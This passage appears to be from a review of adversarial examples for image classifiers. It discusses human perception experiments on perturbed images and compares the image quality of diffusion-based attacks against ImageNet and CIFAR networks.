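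Neither account proves that adversarial training must produce realistic gradients. The cross-entropy loss leaves the energies mostly unconstrained, and the off-manifold argument is rigorous only for linear models. The alignment experiments also do not establish whether robustness causes more meaningful gradients or the reverse, because reliance on large-scale structure could produce both.

The off-manifold account makes the more specific prediction about attacks that start from a photograph. Attacks on moderately robust classifiers should change the photograph in natural-looking ways, and attacks on excessively robust ones should look worse, even though both need large changes. Srinivas and colleagues did not test this prediction, because they compared gradients rather than adversarial images.

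## Experiments with people: when an attack changes what humans see

An attack on a robust classifier may succeed by changing the original image into a recognisable picture of the target class, for example by adding a zebra's stripes to a horse. The new label is then correct, so counting it as an error understates the classifier's robustness. Neither pixel distance nor a second classifier can reliably show whether this has happened, so researchers have to ask people what they see in the image.

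Whether an attack changes what people see can depend on how long they look. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) treat an image's class as unchanged if people with unlimited time still give the original label. Someone who sees the image briefly and gives a different label has therefore made a mistake, as a network might. The researchers acknowledge that this test fails for attacks that also fool people with unlimited time, because there is no better judge of the image's class.

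### Large changes found with robust networks

In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) altered ImageNet photographs of nine kinds of animal and asked 119 people to label them. Viewers saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and then chose one of nine labels, such as dog, crab or insect. The researchers generated the changes by running PGD on four ResNet-50 networks, one ordinary and three adversarially trained with L2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. They focused on changes with an L2 length of up to 30, because random noise of that size does not stop people from recognising the animal.

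At length 30, untargeted changes made with the network trained at a budget of 3 led people to choose a label other than the original about 90% of the time, while changes made with the ordinary network had almost no effect. The 90% figure is ambiguous on its own, because people who recognised nothing and guessed among nine labels would also miss the original 89% of the time. Targeted attacks, which steered photographs toward a chosen animal, are more informative because people picked that animal about 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Blending the photograph with a real picture of the target, within the same limit, had no such effect.

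A change of length 30 is less than a quarter of the typical distance between two ImageNet photographs, but it is not faint. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a picture, it alters each value by about 20 levels out of 255. It is about two and a half times as long as the longest change that an L∞ budget of 8 allows at this image size. The experiment therefore shows that images people assign to another class exist fairly close to ordinary photographs, but not that standard attacks usually produce them.

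Changes typically had to be about twice as large to disrupt people as often as they disrupted a second network of the same kind. Many changes between those two sizes presumably fool the network while leaving the animal recognisable to people, so robust networks still have genuine adversarial examples. Viewing time made little difference between 100 and 800 milliseconds, which suggests that the larger changes don't affect people only because they have too little time to look.

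The effect also depended on how robust the network was trained to be. Changes made with the network trained at a budget of 1 affected people less, and the network trained at a budget of 10 was somewhat less efficient than the one trained at 3. This fits the earlier finding that a classifier's gradients are most meaningful at moderate robustness, although three networks are too few to establish a trend.

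### Attacks within the standard budget

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tested whether the usual CIFAR-10 attack budget of 8 levels out of 255 is small enough to preserve an image's content. They trained a network that was 73.71% accurate under AutoAttack, a record at the time, and collected the 2,629 attacked test images that it got wrong. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 labelled each image and rated their confidence as low or high. The researchers counted an image as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence.

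| Attacked test images | Number | Share of all 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Network gives the original label | 7,371 | 73.7% |
| Network is wrong, image is valid | 1,902 | 19.0% |
| Network is wrong, and most people give the same wrong label | about 284 | 2.8% |
| Network is wrong, and the image shows no clear object | about 443 | 4.4% |

Of the images that the network got wrong, 72% still showed their original class. About 17% had become unclear, and about 11% had become convincing pictures of another class. An unclear image has lost fidelity and probably realism, while a convincing picture of the wrong class may have lost only fidelity.

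The invalid images also limit the score that any classifier can reasonably reach. If people label all 7,371 remaining images correctly, their average accuracy on the attacked test set is 90.46%. Bartoldson and colleagues also found a similar limit by fitting equations to how robustness improves with network size and with the amount and quality of training data. The equations predict that accuracy levels off near 90% even with unlimited resources. A classifier that scored much higher would have to give some images their original labels even though people no longer think those labels fit.

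The close match between the two limits may be partly a coincidence. The human estimate comes from images made to fool one particular network, and attacks on another network would produce different invalid images. The raters also misread more than a tenth of the original images, since their average accuracy works out at about 64% on the 2,629 attacked images and was about 25% higher on the unaltered versions. By subtraction, the attack itself probably accounts for about six of the 9.5 percentage points that people lost. Small or ambiguous photographs account for the rest.

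Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing invalid images from the benchmark, which raises their network's accuracy to 79.49% and estimated human accuracy to 96.46%. However, they looked for invalid images only among those their network had got wrong, so removing them could only raise its score. To compare networks fairly, people would need to check the attacked images for each network.

An altered picture can look like a dog without being close to any dog photograph in the collection, so these results are consistent with the wide gaps that Yang and colleagues measured between classes.

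*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks* (2025) describes similar cases on CIFAR-100, where attacks within a budget of 8 fooled a network and "not infrequently" affected people in the same way. People overwhelmingly labelled one altered image of a house as a road and consistently took an altered image of the sea for a mountain.

A classifier can also be too stable. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) describes small changes to MNIST digits that were meant to alter the digit people see, and 40 people checked whether they did. When such a change succeeds, a classifier that keeps its original answer is wrong. Robustness to all changes up to a fixed size is therefore desirable only where changes of that size don't alter what people see in the image.

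The same problem can arise in adversarial training. Bartoldson and colleagues show an image that is still labelled "horse" but could pass for a dog after the ten-step attack used in training. When changes are large, the method in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) trains the network toward a weighted average of its own predictions for the original image and for a more strongly altered copy, rather than toward the old label.

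### Small biases from ordinary networks

Gaziv and colleagues found almost no effect from ordinary networks, but more sensitive experiments have found a small one. Elsayed and colleagues made changes of 32 levels out of 255 using ten networks at once, modified to imitate the blurring of the human eye. They showed 38 people each image for about 63 milliseconds, followed by a distracting pattern, and asked them to choose between two classes. People made more errors on these images than on images with the same perturbation added upside down, so the amount of noise alone doesn't explain the effect. In another condition, neither option was correct. For example, people had to choose between "dog" and "cat" for an aeroplane altered toward "dog". They chose the targeted class more often than chance.

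In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) describe what appears to be the same brief-viewing experiment, with matching numbers of participants. They report that errors were 4 to 9 percentage points higher than with the upside-down control. In an untimed version with cats and dogs, the error rate was 13.5% for adversarial images and 8.9% for the control. Large changes may therefore have hidden useful parts of some pictures.

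Their later experiments used changes of 2 to 16 levels and no time limit. In one, 389 people saw two altered copies of the same picture, such as an omelette, one steered toward "cat" and the other toward "truck". The question alternated between which copy looked more like a cat and which looked more like a truck. Because of this, and because both copies came from the same picture, a general preference for the cleaner copy could not explain the result.

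With changes of 2 levels, people chose the predicted copy 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A network not used to make the changes chose it 85.3% of the time. Across all four sizes of change, the human bias was about 5 to 7 percentage points above chance. The large number of participants makes this bias statistically reliable, but it would rarely affect an individual decision.

People made relatively few errors when they labelled single images directly, even with changes of 16 levels. The faint changes contain some information about the target class that people can use when nothing else separates the options. But the pictures still show their original content, so they are adversarial examples in the usual sense.

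In another experiment, people judged perturbations made with self-attention networks to look more like the target than those made with convolutional networks, at a rate 10 to 13 percentage points above chance. The self-attention perturbations contained more edge-like structure, and people tended to choose the copy whose perturbation had stronger edges. The visual structure of a perturbation can therefore affect people's judgments even when its maximum size is fixed.

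### Where robust networks and people disagree

An image that moves both a network and a person toward the same label shows that their classes overlap at that point, but not how far they agree elsewhere. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) searched for disagreements by adjusting the input to BigGAN until two robust ImageNet classifiers confidently gave its output different labels, such as "lion" and "race car". They made 1,008 images using pairs drawn from four classifiers. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten people judging each image.

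| Source of the prediction | Agreement with individual people |
|---|---|
| Four classifiers, on images made to target them | 48.6–51.3% |
| The same four, on images made with other pairs | 64.6–72.0% |
| Average of 17 other robust classifiers | 67.3% |
| Average of other participants | 81.3% |

The four rates in the first row are less striking than they look because they have to average about 50%, whatever people choose. The two targeted classifiers make opposite predictions for each image, so exactly one of them matches any given person's choice. A single classifier could still have scored much higher than the others. In the researchers' simulations, one whose predictions matched human choices would have scored about 86% to 88%, far above all four observed rates.

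The 17 other classifiers are better evidence of a general difference between classifiers and people, because the researchers had not used them to make or select the images. They agreed with people considerably less than people agreed with one another, and the more robust ones were not significantly closer to people. But the researchers selected images on which robust classifiers disagreed, so the 67% figure does not estimate agreement on ordinary photographs.

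These results are compatible with those of Gaziv and colleagues, because the region a robust classifier assigns to a class can contain convincing pictures of that class near many photographs, as well as pictures that people would classify differently. The kind of training may matter too. Reznik and colleagues used classifiers trained against L∞ changes, while Gaziv and colleagues mainly used L2 training and found that L∞-trained networks steered people much less effectively.

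*Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) tested how well people recognise images altered in ways that barely change a network's response. People recognised these images better when the network was an L2-robust ResNet-50 than when it was a standard one. Robust training thus seems to bring some of a network's invariances closer to those of human vision, even if its class boundaries remain different.

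### What people's choices can measure

All these experiments tested recognition or bias rather than realism. When Gaziv and colleagues started some targeted attacks from random noise instead of a photograph, people chose the target more often, about 70% of the time, yet the pictures of some classes were unconvincing. Noise contains no original animal to compete with the target, and people choosing among nine labels may need only a few suggestive shapes to pick the target.

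Forced choice can exaggerate people's agreement with a network because they have no option for "none of these". *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people could reliably predict a machine's labels for many kinds of adversarial image, including some that look like television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* attributes much of this agreement to educated guesses from superficial features such as colour. When the researchers controlled the choice of images, the available labels and other details, agreement fell to near chance.

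The number of participants can also give a misleading impression of precision. Gaziv and colleagues recruited 119 people but required answers from only two of them for each image. The CIFAR-10 study had only three human raters, all familiar with the dataset and the purpose of the research. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) recruited 400 people to read digits generated to be ambiguous, and excluded 154 after checking their answers. The remaining 116,715 answers covered 19,943 images, or about six per image. Six answers give only a rough idea of what people see in an image designed to divide opinion.

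The low resolution of CIFAR-10 images makes the results harder to generalise, because a few altered pixels can remove an ear or suggest a beak. The share of invalid images may not be the same for larger photographs, where the same budget per pixel leaves more detail intact.

Asking people whether an image has been altered comes closer to measuring its quality. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), 330 people saw examples of weak and strong perturbations, then judged whether each of 50 images had been perturbed. This measures how well people detect a kind of damage they have been shown, which they may do even when the object is clear. The ratings that Fazlija and colleagues collected are a better guide to realism.

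### Clearer images that become less varied

In *L-WISE*, Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues (2024) used a robust ResNet-50 to make photographs easier to recognise. They altered each image to raise the logit of its correct class, the reverse of an ordinary untargeted attack. Sixty-two people saw photographs of 16 kinds of animal for 17 milliseconds each. Their accuracy rose from 75% on the originals to 84% with changes of L2 norm 20. Three standard ways of improving contrast and lighting had no significant effect on accuracy, although they changed the images more.

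The researchers also used the method to teach people unfamiliar categories. Learners began with easier, more strongly enhanced images and gradually moved to harder, less altered ones. On new, unaltered images, accuracy rose from 47% to 60% for moth species and from 38% to 47% for skin lesions, with chance at 25% in both tasks. The paper reports gains of 58% and 72% because it counts only accuracy above chance. Most groups had about 30 people. Learners who saw enhanced images without the selection of easier ones reached 58% for moths and 45% for skin lesions, so much of the benefit may come from the enhancement.

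Strong enhancement tended to turn pictures of benign moles into similar smooth, uniform blobs. This made them easier to distinguish from melanomas, which are often irregular, but removed much of the variation found in real moles. A robust classifier's gradient strengthens whatever separates one class from the others, so an image can become a clearer example of its class while becoming less like the photographs the classifier was trained on.

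## Comparing attacks: does staying close to natural images improve quality?

If adversarial images look bad because natural images like them are rare, an attack that keeps its images probable under a model of natural images should produce better-looking ones. Several recent attacks use diffusion models to do this. Researchers compare these attacks mainly to find which works best, but the results are also evidence about whether low probability explains poor image quality, provided that the attacks differ in little besides how probable their images are.

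### A learned distance in place of a pixel distance

A pixel-distance penalty is large when an animal's fur falls slightly differently, even though the picture looks much the same. A diffusion model fine-tuned on the original photograph replaces this penalty with a learned one that stays small for such changes. The classifier's gradient pushes the image toward a misclassification, and each denoising step pulls it back toward a plausible variation of the photograph.

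Zhang, Zhang and Wischik tested this by attacking an ordinary ResNet-50 with altered versions of 1,000 ImageNet photographs. An attack succeeded if the model gave any wrong label. Annotators saw each original beside its altered version and were asked which one a computer had modified. If they could not tell the two apart, they would be wrong about half the time. The four attacks used for comparison alter colour or texture.

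| Attack | Fooled ResNet-50 | Annotators chose the wrong picture |
|---|---|---|
| NCF | 94.2% | 2.6% |
| cAdv | 93.3% | 16.9% |
| ACE | 91.2% | 11.2% |
| ColorFool | 90.4% | 6.7% |
| Diffusion model, weak classifier influence | 84.5% | 31.2% |
| Diffusion model, medium influence | 88.4% | 28.3% |
| Diffusion model, strong influence | 91.3% | 25.4% |

ACE and the strongest diffusion setting fooled the network equally often, but annotators missed the diffusion model's changes more than twice as often as ACE's. Giving the classifier more influence made the diffusion attack more successful but also easier to spot.

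The experiment shows that a learned distance beats recolouring, but it doesn't test whether it beats a Gaussian, because none of the other attacks limits pixel distance. An ordinary ResNet-50 is also a poor target for that comparison, because pixel attacks can fool it with changes that people hardly notice and might well have done better than 31%.

The MNIST experiment comes closer, because its victim network was adversarially trained. The researchers made 1,800 targeted digits with each attack and adjusted the settings until people read about 90% of them as the original digit. With a Gaussian distance distribution, 30.2% of the digits fooled the network. With a learned one, all of them did, but only because the researchers discarded failures. Results on other networks are fairer, because the researchers didn't filter the digits for success on those networks. Digits made with the learned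 distance fooled an ordinary network of the same architecture 61.4% of the time, against 17.4% for the Gaussian, and an adversarially trained ResNet 18.5% of the time, against 8.8%. Some of this advantage may still come from selection, because digits that fool one network often fool others.

Fazlija and colleagues collected ratings for photographs, and this diffusion attack looked the most realistic against a robust classifier but rarely fooled it. A small overlap between the victim and distance distributions therefore doesn't have to produce poor images. If the distance distribution is strict enough, the attack mostly fails instead.

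### Many pictures of the same object

The concept-based attack of Zhang, Ding and colleagues widens the learned distance by fine-tuning the diffusion model on 30 pictures of one object. The researchers attacked an ordinary ResNet-50 for every combination of 26 objects and 30 target classes, which gave 780 images per method.

For each combination, they drew ten samples and kept one. They also ran both attacks with a single draw. In the table, HyperIQA, ARNIQA and TReS are no-reference quality models, while NIMA-AVA and MUSIQ-AVA predict how attractive people would find a photograph. Higher scores are better throughout.

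| Measure | Clean images | Single image, one draw | Concept, one draw | Single image, best of ten | Concept, best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the target class | – | 26.0% | 81.4% | 59.2% | 97.8% |
| People saw the same item | – | – | – | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| CLIP similarity | 1 | 0.895 | 0.818 | 0.858 | 0.828 |
| HyperIQA | 0.726 | 0.680 | 0.688 | 0.668 | 0.695 |
| ARNIQA | 0.767 | 0.722 | 0.719 | 0.701 | 0.734 |
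| TReS | 93.2 | 86.4 | 89.0 | 84.3 | 90.4 |
| NIMA-AVA | 4.56 | 4.57 | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.76 |
| MUSIQ-AVA | 4.38 | 4.30 | 4.50 | 4.31 | 4.53 |

In the main comparison (the last two columns), the concept attack did better than the single-image attack on every measure except CLIP similarity. Its HyperIQA score was almost halfway from the single-image attack's score to that of clean images.

The concept images scored higher than the clean images on both aesthetic measures. The clean images had no damage for an attack to remove, so these scores must depend on something other than damage, such as the lighting or the background.

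CLIP similarity and the human ratings moved in opposite directions because they measure different things. CLIP compares whole pictures, so a new background lowers the score. Five annotators judged only whether two pictures showed the "same item", using instructions about shape, accessories and colour, so a new pose or setting did not lower the rating. They were not asked whether the picture looked real, but they were told to answer no if a colour difference made the item harder to recognise. NCF recolours a photograph and keeps its layout, so it had the highest CLIP similarity of all the attacks (0.873) and the lowest human rating (0.19).

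### How selection affected the scores

Much of the concept attack's quality gain came from choosing among samples. In the single-draw columns, its HyperIQA advantage shrinks from 0.027 to 0.008, and its ARNIQA score is slightly lower than that of the single-image attack. Its advantage in success remains large.

The researchers kept the sample for which ResNet-50 ranked the target class highest. If several samples tied, they took the one with the lowest probability for the target. About eight in ten concept samples reached the target, so the researchers could usually pick the least extreme of several successes. On average, fewer than three in ten single-image samples did, and the researchers often kept whichever sample had moved furthest toward the target. Choosing from ten samples therefore raised HyperIQA for the concept attack and lowered it for the single-image attack.

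When the researchers instead broke ties in favour of the highest target probability, the concept attack's success rate stayed the same, but the human rating fell from 0.97 to 0.88 and HyperIQA from 0.695 to 0.681. Changing only how they chose among successful samples therefore affected the human rating about half as much as switching from one picture to many.

The single-draw success rates also somewhat support the overlap account. If every combination of object and target had a 26% chance of success per draw, about 95% of combinations would succeed at least once in ten draws, but only 59% did. Some targets must have been almost impossible to reach from some photographs, and the wider model made most of them reachable.

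### Other differences between the two attacks

Stable Diffusion XL, which generated the concept model's training pictures, may tend to produce clean backgrounds and flattering light. This might explain why the aesthetic scores are higher than those of real photographs. The concept model also trained for about eight hours per object, while the single-image model trained for only 20 minutes because longer training on one picture makes it collapse.

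Several controls could separate these causes:

| Possible cause of the higher scores | Control |
|---|---|
| The concept model makes better pictures even without an attack | Sample both models with the classifier's influence switched off |
| Generated training pictures look more polished | Train the concept model on real photographs only |
| A new pose or background raises the scores | Train on sets that vary only the pose or only the background |
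| The concept attack has more successes to choose from | Pick at random among the successful samples of each attack |
| The concept model trains for longer | Compare quality at several training lengths |
| The images have higher density | Estimate density with a separate model and compare images from the same attack |

The first control matters most because the published scores combine the quality lost to the attack with the quality of the generator. The loss from the attack is the difference in quality between samples generated with and without the classifier's influence. Only the last control tests density directly.

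### The same gain against ordinary and robust networks

If the overlap argument is right, widening the distance distribution should help more against robust models than against ordinary ones. Zhang, Ding and colleagues repeated the attacks on four more networks, including an adversarially trained ResNet-50, but did not collect human ratings for these.

| Victim | Success, single image | Success, concept | HyperIQA, single image | HyperIQA, concept |
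|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 59.2% | 97.8% | 0.668 | 0.695 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 51.2% | 97.3% | 0.681 | 0.700 |
| ViT-Base | 63.9% | 85.5% | 0.680 | 0.708 |
| ConvNeXt | 60.4% | 94.7% | 0.670 | 0.693 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 61.3% | 94.2% | 0.662 | 0.688 |

The gains for the adversarially trained network look like those for the others. The researchers don't describe its training, so it may be only slightly robust. Even so, robustness can't explain why ordinary networks gain this much.

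Almost invisible changes are enough to fool ordinary networks, so a small overlap can hardly explain why the single-image attack so often failed against them. The diffusion attack may miss such changes because denoising tends to remove faint patterns, or because the classifier has too little influence at each step. A wider model leaves more freedom to follow the classifier's gradient, which alone could raise the success rate.

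The concept images also rarely fooled other networks. With the usual selection rule, five other ordinary networks assigned the target label to at most 0.26% of the images. Choosing the most confident samples raised this to at most 2.82%. If the images had contained convincing features of the target, other networks should have assigned that label more often. Most of the images probably combine a natural-looking picture of the object with patterns that affect ResNet-50 in particular.

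### Steering toward images that share two classes

*NatADiff* (Collins, French et al., 2025) explains why a diffusion model guided by an ordinary classifier tends to produce such images. The diffusion model pulls the sample toward natural images, while the classifier pulls it toward the nearest input classified as the target class, and that input is often almost identical to a natural image. In the paper's examples, images generated with and without the classifier's gradient are nearly identical.

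The NatADiff attack aims to generate natural images that are still misclassified, like the real photographs that a classifier gets wrong. These errors often involve misleading context, as when a network that has learned to associate sharks with the sea fails on a shark lying on sand. NatADiff therefore generates a new picture from a prompt for the true class, mixed with a prompt that names both the true and the target class. It also averages the classifier's output over several transformed copies of the picture, which weakens the influence of faint noise and brings out visible features of the target.

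In early experiments, averaging alone removed many of the adversarial images closest to the natural ones. The researchers suspect that the classifier then pushed the sample off the image manifold. The combined prompt helps by moving the sample toward images that naturally contain elements of both classes, such as a photograph of a dog beside a cat.

*Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measured the quality of NatADiff's pictures alongside that of its own attack, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs and two measures on which lower is better. The unaltered photographs had a Fréchet distance of 57.8 from the reference images, compared with 66.1 for NatADiff's pictures. On NIQE, which measures how far a picture departs from the usual statistics of natural photographs, the unaltered photographs scored 5.64 and NatADiff's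 pictures 6.74. NatADiff's pictures were somewhat less natural by both measures, but not badly degraded. The comparison doesn't include pictures that the same diffusion model generated without an attack, so the loss could come from the generator rather than the attack.

### The cost of a pull toward another class

Chen and colleagues also ran an experiment that isolates one factor better than the other comparisons do. Their attack partly converts an existing photograph to noise and then denoises it in five steps, making small changes along the way that lower the victim's confidence in the correct label. It estimates useful changes by querying the victim with many slightly different images, so it does not need the victim's gradients.

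In some runs, they also steered the image toward the wrong class to which the victim model currently assigned the highest probability. The steering uses what the diffusion model has learned about that class, so it leads toward natural images of the class and not just toward inputs that the victim mislabels. The table shows results for one version of the attack, averaged over eleven ordinary networks.

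| Setting | Queries per step | Victim accuracy | Fréchet distance | LPIPS | NIQE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered photographs | – | 89.4% | 57.8 | – | 5.64 |
| No pull | 60 | 21.3% | 59.4 | 0.108 | 5.19 |
| Moderate pull | 60 | 14.6% | 62.8 | 0.133 | 5.18 |
| Strong pull | 60 | 11.7% | 67.5 | 0.164 | 5.17 |
| No pull | 120 | 12.1% | 59.6 | 0.107 | 5.20 |

The last two rows are the most informative because their attacks succeed about equally often. Using more queries to reach that success rate barely changed the Fréchet distance, but a strong pull raised it by about eight points. Across all six versions of the attack, the pull raised the distance by 2.1 to 9.3 points.

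LPIPS also rose, so the images moved further from their originals. NIQE hardly changed, which suggests that the pull toward another class added features of that class rather than grain. The higher Fréchet distance may partly reflect this change of content, since it depends on what the images show as well as how natural they look. An attack guided by a model of natural images can thus still reduce image quality if the model pulls the images toward the wrong class.

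NIQE has its own problem here, because every setting scored better than the unaltered photographs. Denoising probably caused this by smoothing away some of the photographs' natural irregularity.

A gentler method, which searched for a small change to the original class's prompt without naming another class, raised the Fréchet distance by at most 0.7 points. The version in the table lowered the victim models' accuracy to 15.4%, with a Fréchet distance of 60.1. It was about as successful as a moderate pull and reduced image quality much less.

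Chen and colleagues also attacked four adversarially trained networks. Without a pull and with 60 queries per step, the attack reduced their average accuracy to 15.5% at a Fréchet distance of 59.2. It was more successful than against the ordinary networks, with about the same image quality. This is only weak evidence against the prediction that attacks on robust networks produce worse images, because the four networks come from early forms of adversarial training, which gave much less protection than later ones. Their class regions may be no closer to human categories than those of ordinary networks.

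### Diffusion models alone do not guarantee quality

*IDATA* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes a broader comparison and shows how much diffusion-based attacks differ from one another. The researchers made adversarial images against one network and tested them on ten others. The table gives some of the results for images made against ResNet-50. The set again contained 1,000 photographs, with a Fréchet distance of 57.8 before any attack.

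| Attack | Method | Errors on other networks | Fréchet distance | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PI-FGSM | Pixel noise | 48.7% | 97.9 | 0.136 |
| ReColorAdv | Colour changes | 39.4% | 63.4 | 0.154 |
| VENOM | Diffusion model | 55.6% | 80.2 | 0.169 |
| ACA | Diffusion model | 60.5% | 76.6 | 0.378 |
| DiffAttack | Diffusion model | 60.9% | 62.6 | 0.137 |
| IDATA | Diffusion model | 62.7% | 59.8 | 0.133 |

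Pixel noise had by far the worst Fréchet distance, as the density account predicts. But VENOM and ACA, which fooled other networks more often than a simple recolouring attack, also had much worse Fréchet distances than that attack. ACA and DiffAttack can be compared more fairly because they caused almost the same number of errors. Both use a diffusion model, yet their Fréchet distances differ by 14 points. How much an attack lets the model redraw the photograph seems to matter more than whether it uses a diffusion model.

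IDATA, the researchers' own attack, changes only coarse patterns in the diffusion model's representation of the image. In a separate test, this restriction lowered LPIPS from 0.162 to 0.143 and the success rate from 67.1% to 64.4%. IDATA also minimises LPIPS as part of the attack, so its low LPIPS partly reflects that optimisation.

Scores for the same attack can differ between studies. Pan and colleagues report Fréchet distances between 76.6 and 85.3 for ACA, depending on the network used to make the images. Chen and colleagues report an average of 64.8, although both studies used sets of 1,000 images and reported the same score for unaltered photographs. The two studies report nearly the same score for DiffAttack. Settings or implementation can therefore change scores by as much as the differences researchers attribute to better methods.

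### A new picture or an altered photograph

An attack on a photograph tests whether someone can change that photograph to fool a network without visible damage. Generating a new picture of the same object tests whether the network mislabels any natural-looking picture of it. The second task is easier in principle because it allows every picture the first allows and many more.

Suppose an attacker had thousands of real photographs of one corgi and searched them for ones that a network mislabels. Those photographs would be perfectly realistic because nobody had altered them, so their quality would not show how an attack damages an image. The concept-based attack lies between this search and an ordinary attack, so its better quality may partly come from having more pictures to choose from. A targeted attack benefits less from this choice, because the network would mistake few photographs of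 a corgi for a goldfish.

Definitions differ on whether such pictures count as adversarial examples. Collins and colleagues include any natural image that a classifier mislabels. The narrower definition requires an altered original, so mislabeling an unaltered photograph is an ordinary error, though the photograph may still be useful for finding a network's weaknesses.

Measures of fidelity also don't work for new pictures. NatADiff had an LPIPS distance of 0.738 from the original photographs, compared with 0.143 for DiffAttack, but as Chen and colleagues point out, NatADiff's score compares two different pictures of the same class. The large distance doesn't show that NatADiff damaged the image. People can still judge whether a new picture shows the same corgi, but that is a much looser requirement than keeping the look of one photograph.

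New pictures also make it harder to decide the correct label. Zhang, Ding and colleagues note that attacks designed to fool many networks often add clear features of the target class, and that some researchers accept pictures containing a whole object of that class. If a picture shows a dog beside a bowl with a goldfish in it, "goldfish" is a reasonable label. Such a picture may be sharp and realistic, but people would have to check whether the network has made a mistake.
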